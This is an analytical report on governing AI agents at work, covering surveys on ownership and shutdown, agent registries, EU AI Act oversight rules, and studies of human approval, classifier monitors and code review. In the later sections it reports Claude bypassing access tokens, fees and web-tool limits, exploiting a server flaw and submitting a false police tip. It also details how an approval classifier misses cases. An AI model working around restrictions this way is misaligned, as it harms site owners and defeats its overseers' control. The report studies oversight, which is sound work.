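Even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about six points, and people who answer a survey on agent security may not be typical. Eighteen percent reported that their organizations had no agents. If they answered the later questions, some of the "unsure" answers came from organizations with no agents to manage.

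### Ownership, removal and the off switch

In Baron's survey, 28 percent of respondents said the security team was mainly responsible for AI agents' access, 21 percent named development or engineering, 19 percent IT and 9 percent the identity team. Only 9 percent reported no clear owner. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access* reported these results under the headline claim that nobody knows the answer at most companies, which the figures don't support. Baron calls this ownership fragmented, but much of the variation is between organizations, and that doesn't make any one of them disorganized.

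Naming a team to manage AI agents still falls well short of giving each agent an owner. A security team can set the login rules for every agent without knowing whether anybody still needs the one that matches invoices.

Baron also asked who is usually responsible when an agent does something unintended. Twenty-eight percent of respondents named security or IT, 25 percent named development or engineering, and 18 percent named business or product owners. Fifteen percent were unsure, and only 6 percent named the user who had set the agent to work. Few respondents would hold a user like Maria responsible, but an investigator who opens the log will find her name in it.

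The people responsible for AI systems may also be unable to supervise them. Two-thirds of the 2,000 technology executives in an IBM study had to take responsibility for AI systems they could not realistically supervise, according to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*. IBM sells AI products and consulting, so it benefits if executives feel they need help.

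The evidence on creating and removing agents' accounts comes from a survey commissioned by another vendor, Oasis Security, which sells software for managing machine identities. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) reports that more than 16 percent of organizations do not track new AI identities, and that 78 percent lack documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing them. The 78 percent would include organizations with an informal procedure, or a written one that nobody had approved.

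BriefGlance's *AI Identity Security Lags, Exposing Enterprises to Growing Risk* reports that the survey had 383 respondents and took place in August and September 2025. That is early for a survey of agents. Most respondents also counted service accounts and API keys as AI identities, so some may have been describing the older problem of machine accounts.

A third company, Strata, commissioned a survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, in which only 18 percent of respondents were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents. The Alliance used the results to call for the "same rigor historically reserved for human users", but the audits of USCIS and ICE suggest that controls on human users are often less rigorous than this implies. These surveys would be much better evidence of a double standard if they compared agents with staff at the same organizations.

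Human approval is fairly common. In Baron's survey, 53 percent required a person to approve or review an agent's high-impact or sensitive actions. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that the share in the SANS survey was nearly four in ten, and that no safeguard was used by more than 40 percent of organizations. The difference may come from the surveys' wording, since an organization can require approval for large payments and nothing else. Neither figure measures how carefully people read the requests.

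ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) is a larger and more independent source, based on a poll of more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and related fields. ISACA is a professional association that sells training and certificates, so it has some interest in the subject, but it does not sell agent identity software. Of those polled, 56 percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and another 32 percent believed they could do it within an hour.

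IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reported that 39 percent of respondents in the same poll did not know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. The share with a formal, comprehensive AI policy had risen from 28 to 38 percent in a year.

By contrast, 64 percent of Baron's respondents were moderately or very confident that they could rapidly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. Both results could be right, since many of ISACA's respondents work in audit or privacy and would not shut off a system themselves, and ISACA's poll covered AI systems in general. But confidence doesn't show that revoking access would work. A company could learn more by switching off its invoice agent at a quiet time, measuring how long that takes, and checking what else stops working.

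### Sponsors, registries and digital employees

The 2021 federal playbook recommended a sponsor and a custodian for some digital workers. Technology companies now sell products that apply the same idea with more automation. NIST's specialists want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. They also report that many vendors are building registries of agents.

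A registry could solve the problem that made the exit process fail for service accounts. When Maria resigns, the company can look up the agents she sponsors and ask her manager to name a new sponsor or retire the agents. In Okta's product, removing an agent from the registry also revokes its access. Microsoft has opened a preview of Entra Agent ID, which ITPro describes as a way to manage agents with existing tools. Its design includes a human sponsor accountable for an agent's purpose and life cycle.

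Some companies go further and present agents as colleagues. BNY, a large US bank, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that it had dozens of "digital employees" with company logins and human managers, and that their work included checking payment instructions. Assigning a manager to an agent doesn't establish how closely it is supervised, since the manager might sample its work every week or never look at it.

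Government work on standards is at an earlier stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues dates from February 2026. NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE) has since released a summary of the comments, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", a term the center now uses in place of AI). Galluzzo called the demonstration project "planned" in the notice for his November 2026 talk. Established standards already let companies issue short-lived, narrowly limited credentials to software, so they don't need to wait for the project.

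Many of these products exist, but there is much less evidence that organizations use them. The best figure is Baron's 36 percent with dedicated identities for at least some agents. Only half as many based access on the agent's own permissions, perhaps because an organization could give an agent its own identity and still copy Maria's permissions to it. Sponsors and registries could also exist only on paper, like GSA's bot reviews, which nobody carried out.

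### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on supervising AI at work, but they cover only "high-risk" systems and do not apply yet. The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and a deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents. An agent is therefore high-risk only if it meets the same test as any other AI system.

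The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. It requires a provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, though being aware of it only partly solved the problem in Skitka's experiment.

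The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of organizations that deploy high-risk AI systems. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the EU AI Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

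Article 26 requires more than naming someone on paper, though it does not require a person to check every decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough.

These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for enforcing the Act.

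Most systems already in use on the starting date will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A company that introduces a hiring agent in November 2027 therefore has a reason not to redesign it. It is less clear whether the rules would apply if the agent's supplier replaced the underlying model a few months later.

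The listed purposes fall into eight areas, which Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer examples of where the limits lie. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) goes through those from working life:

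| What the system does | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants or scores their answers | High-risk |
| Assigns work by reliability or responsiveness to customers | High-risk |
| Extracts information from CVs, or schedules interviews | Exempt, but the provider has to register it |
| Compiles performance records into a report for managers | Exempt, but the provider has to register it |
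| Assigns work by availability or location | Not high-risk |

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. A company that builds its own agent to sift CVs, or uses a general-purpose AI tool to do so, can also become a provider, which has much heavier duties.

These rules don't cover most ordinary office agents. An agent that pays suppliers, writes code, books travel or answers general questions from staff has no listed purpose, unless someone also uses it for something like ranking employees. Articles 14 and 26 may therefore not apply to an agent with full access to a company's bank account, even though they apply to one that ranks ten applicants for a summer job. That is reasonable for a law meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it leaves companies to decide how carefully to protect their own money.

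Some lighter duties in the AI Act apply to more systems. Since August 2026, its transparency rules have covered agents that interact with people or generate content, which could include an invoice agent that emails suppliers. Deployers of any AI system must also support their staff's understanding of AI. Until the European Parliament and Council weakened that duty in July, organizations had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

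Other laws apply whether or not a system is high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several, including the GDPR, which covers data protection, and the NIS2 Directive, which covers cybersecurity. The GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement that significantly affect people. NIS2 requires the organizations it covers to have policies on access control, which would include the accounts their agents use. In the United States, public companies must maintain internal control over their financial reporting, and those controls must cover an agent that records and pays bills. But these laws leave companies to work out how to supervise an agent.

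The AI Act will eventually make scrutiny of software stricter than scrutiny of staff in hiring. From December 2027, a new AI system that sorts job applications will need six months of automatic logs and an assigned overseer with the power to stop the process, neither of which is required for a recruiter who sorts applications by hand.

### Software, staff or neither

Organizations so far seem to govern agents mainly as software. Workload identities and shared service accounts were the two most common answers in Baron's survey, and respondents to the Oasis survey saw AI identities as much the same as older machine accounts. EU law also treats a high-risk agent largely as a product that its provider must assess, document and register before sale, though the duty to assign a competent overseer is closer to how an employer treats staff.

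This makes sense for testing and credentials, which software handles better than people do. It works less well for deciding what an agent is allowed to do. An ordinary program's code limits what it can do with permissions it doesn't need, but an agent can find ways to use them. Someone therefore has to keep reviewing what the agent should have access to, as a good manager would for a clerk.

Agents that work under an employee's login fit neither model, because they have a clerk's access without a clerk's screening and no account of their own for the IT department to review. Maria's manager can truthfully confirm each year that she still needs her access, even if the agent should have lost it months ago. If the agent pays 10,000 invoices in her name, her appraisal may credit her with the work. Making Maria formally responsible for the agent could be sensible, since she knows the suppliers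 and would recognize a strange bill. She would need the authority to stop the agent, time to check its work, and a log that separates its payments from hers.

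## How people approve and review the work of AI agents

If Maria becomes responsible for the invoice agent, she can approve its actions one at a time or check the results when it finishes. Most of the evidence on how people do either comes from programming. In early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of what agents did through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

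### Approving actions one at a time

When manual approval is switched on, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users were approving 93 percent of these requests in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

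Those rates suggest inattention but don't prove it. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100 percent, so it would be hard to tell them apart by their approval rates. The rate may also have risen from 93 to 97 percent either because users stopped reading or because the agent started proposing better commands.

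Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts a job, which suggests that they push back when they have something to judge. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, since a programmer might reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, while few people have an opinion on a request to list the files in a folder. Maria would find it easier to assess one plan to pay 40 invoices and hold two than dozens of requests to open files.

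Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

### People against an automated check

To find out how well people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead.

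The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. If Maria caught 13.6 percent of the invoice agent's errors instead of the 80 percent assumed earlier, a $1 review would pay for itself only where an error would cost more than about $1,470, up from $250.

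The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone, which is a small gain for having a person answer every prompt.

The test probably understates how well people do at work, because a tester has no customer data to lose. A programmer guarding a live database may read more carefully. The classifier's result is also incomplete. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands this one would have blocked in the same sessions.

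Anthropic's March figures partly fill that gap. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. But it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision, and also hides whatever the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

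In accounts payable, this design couldn't always distinguish legitimate payments from fraudulent ones. Suppose Maria tells her agent to pay a supplier, and it asks to send $40,000 to a new account number. The classifier would receive her instruction and the number, but not where the agent found the number. It would therefore have to treat a number from the company's records the same as one from a fraudster's email.

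Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users choose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Separately, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of agents' work. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it.

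Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. An agent that works for hours without waiting for approval is worth more to customers, and Anthropic reports that business customers who use the classifier submit about 25 percent more code changes. In the same August post, it announced that the classifier would replace prompts by default in new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In October it said it would extend the change to most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

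Removing approval prompts removes a person from the process, but it doesn't clearly reduce scrutiny if that person was catching only one in seven dangerous commands. The prompts also have no direct equivalent for human staff, because employers don't make a clerk ask permission to open each file.

### Watching instead of approving

People can also let an agent run and step in when they see a problem. The Decoder describes a February 2026 Anthropic study of this approach. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

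Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. A new user who approves each step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user gives the agent more freedom and intervenes when something goes wrong. Managers similarly check everything new staff do at first, then check less. But users who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, and those who had a bad experience with automatic approval may have quit before then.

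More interruptions also don't always mean more scrutiny. In 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17 percent, they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even experienced users let about 91 percent of turns run without interrupting. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

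The same study found some form of human oversight on 87 percent of the actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but on only 67 percent in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, but a company that supervised its staff this way would check simple work more often than difficult work.

### Reviewing finished code

The fairest comparison between agents and people comes from pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review before they become part of a project. Agents and people submit them to the same projects, often to the same reviewers.

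Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared 9,616 pull requests from agents with 5,574 from people in the same projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Agents' requests received a review more often (71 percent, against 65 percent for people's). A human took part in about 30 percent of either kind, and AI tools did the rest of the reviewing.

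The paper's main finding, that most AI-generated requests receive no review, comes from a larger set of 33,596 agent requests, which has no comparable set of human requests. In projects that had requests from both agents and people, 29 percent of agents' requests had no recorded review, compared with 35 percent of people's.

So far the agents' work seems to get at least as much scrutiny. The comments that humans wrote suggest otherwise:

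| | Agents' requests | People's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Comments by humans | 6,354 | 4,412 |
| of which instructions to AI tools | 1,647 | 72 |
| of which commands to other automation | 543 | 212 |
| of which evaluative comments | 4,164 | 4,128 |
| Evaluative comments per request | 4,164 ÷ 9,616 = 0.43 | 4,128 ÷ 5,574 = 0.74 |

Humans therefore wrote about 42 percent fewer evaluative comments on each agent's request than on each person's. Some of the instructions to AI tools may reflect careful reading, since a reviewer has to find an error before telling the agent to fix it. But even if all of them counted as evaluation, agents' requests would average 0.60 evaluative comments, compared with 0.75 for people's.

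Duma and colleagues counted every human comment that wasn't addressed to a tool as "evaluative", including "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so the category includes comments that contain little or no evaluation. They also could not count reviewers who read the code and approved it without commenting, and they did not adjust for the size of the change. If agents submit smaller changes, people may have less to say about each one.

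### Why the code-review studies disagree

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, appear to have found that reviewers scrutinize AI-written code more than human-written code. AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of comments than human-written code, which averaged 1.76 rounds.

The two results are compatible because they have different denominators. Duma's team divided by all pull requests, including those nobody commented on. Zhong and colleagues counted only conversations a human reviewer started about a particular piece of code, 6,519 on agents' code and 116,874 on people's. They also counted replies, so a conversation doubles in length when an agent answers a reviewer's single comment, even though the reviewer hasn't looked at anything more. About two-thirds of the conversations on agents' code continued with the agent, whereas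 just under half of those on people's code went beyond a single round.

In one 16-turn conversation, an agent promised to open a second pull request and then admitted that it couldn't. Conversations like that take up a reviewer's time without improving the review. Reviewers also asked agents fewer questions. When they opened a conversation, they were trying to understand the code in 17 percent of their comments on AI-written code, compared with 31 percent on human-written code.

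Results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that for 40.1 percent of agents' requests to change code, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The equivalent figure for human-written requests was 21.5 percent. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. A company would face the same question if an employee were the only person to approve payments that her own agent had prepared.

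The results also depend on the period studied. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among agents' requests that projects accepted, the share with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14 percent by early 2026. This is good evidence that people once checked agents' code less than human code, and that this difference had largely disappeared by early 2026. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite work by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if people review more of the requests but give each review less attention.

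*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of ordinary pull requests. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate was below 30 percent. This pattern would fit a shortage of reviewers' time better than a general habit of trusting AI.

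Reviewers say they are stricter with AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners, of whom 61 percent said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. If they were still unsure at the end of a review, 44 percent said they would block an AI-written change, and 19 percent said they would block a human-written one. What people report in a survey may differ from what they do in practice. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labeling the revision as human or AI work made no statistically supported difference to their decisions, much as Kahn's cadets responded similarly to human and AI advice. More complicated code led the developers to accept more wrong revisions.

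Ownership seems to affect review too. In the same survey, 29 percent named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share who did so for a human-written one. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that reviewers were more willing to spend time on AI-written changes that came with evidence, a limited scope and someone to maintain the code afterwards. Naming an owner for an agent would give the company someone to contact, and might also get the agent's work read more carefully.

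In Duma's comparison, AI tools were the only reviewers of about 41 percent of agents' requests and 35 percent of people's, so it matters what those tools look for. In *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), security was the theme of 2.0 percent of 2,000 AI-written reviews, compared with 19.1 percent of human ones. Engineers acted on security comments about as often whether an AI tool or a person had written them, so the tools' main weakness was that they raised security too rarely.

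Some agents also review their own work, though few finance departments would let a clerk approve their own payments. The Zhong team found only a small number of conversations in which an AI reviewer examined an agent's code, and in 94 percent of them the same agent had written and reviewed the code.

### Finding out afterwards

Some actions get past an organization's checks, and it discovers them only later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several that Claude took on real websites and servers. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House,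 and said the cases it had found so far had minimal impact.

One of those agencies was the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Anthropic set the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

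That was 81 days later, which includes the time taken to find the submission and to report it. The police had not known about the tip, and *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports their complaint that Anthropic had not informed them for months. When they looked, they found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them, so the website's check prevented harm rather than any check by Anthropic.

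Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and is changing its training to make such behavior less likely, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The broad restriction makes sense because copies of a model share their faults, whereas an employer probably wouldn't cut off internet access for the whole staff because one person sent a false tip.

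Anthropic had already added an automatic safeguard in September. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for a model aggressively probing or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If it detects any of these, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A safeguard like this might not have stopped the police tip, because the task involved real web pages and the model could reach the form without escaping from anything.

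Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not finish a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This is also a concern for automated approval, which depends partly on Claude's compliance. When the classifier in Claude Code blocks an action, it tells Claude to find a safer way and not to get around the block. As a safeguard, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

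### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user who receives those requests will be in poor condition to answer them, because "oversight degrades the overseer".

They start from the fact that a person using an agent has two jobs. Maria wants the invoices paid, but she also has to judge each step the agent takes, and there is more material than she can read. So she takes shortcuts, such as reading the agent's plan and assuming the agent will follow it. Over time her own skills fade, as Bainbridge warned. The developer may then train the next agent on approvals like hers. If tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the training rewards the agent for writing more of them.

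Anthropic's test supports the first part of this argument, since people caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But a decline within one session looks like tiredness or habit, which might pass after a night's sleep. Losing a skill takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for it comes largely from self-reports and studies of other activities, including one that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. They present the training loop as a possibility rather than an observation.

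The two problems need different remedies. Breaks and rotation would help with tiredness, but Maria would need regular practice without the agent to keep her knowledge of suppliers. Mitchell and colleagues propose both, along with planting errors and having the overseer decide before seeing the agent's answer. They also want overseers not to benefit from approving work, which would rule out judging Maria by how many invoices her agent pays.

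Several of their proposals involve monitoring the overseer, for example by checking whether she spends less time on each review while approving just as much. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data in appraisals. A company that adopted such monitoring to supervise its agent better could end up watching Maria more closely than before.

Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why people might not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorize actions, and agents are improving too quickly for users to catch up. The second reason is weaker, because better agents may also make fewer mistakes that users need to catch.

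A more serious objection is that automated checks can do better than tired people. The classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and it did not get worse with practice or boredom. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this, since they recommend automatic checks for anything that does not require judgment. Checking whether a command deletes a database requires no judgment, but deciding whether the user wanted it deleted does. Misjudging consent was the classifier's most common mistake in the misses Anthropic examined.

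People would then decide only the cases that need judgment, after long periods in which the classifier had handled everything else. Bainbridge would expect them to judge those cases badly. But someone who sees three prompts a week may read them more carefully than someone who has already answered 50 that day. Anthropic could test this by repeating its experiment with people who see only the prompts its classifier passes on.
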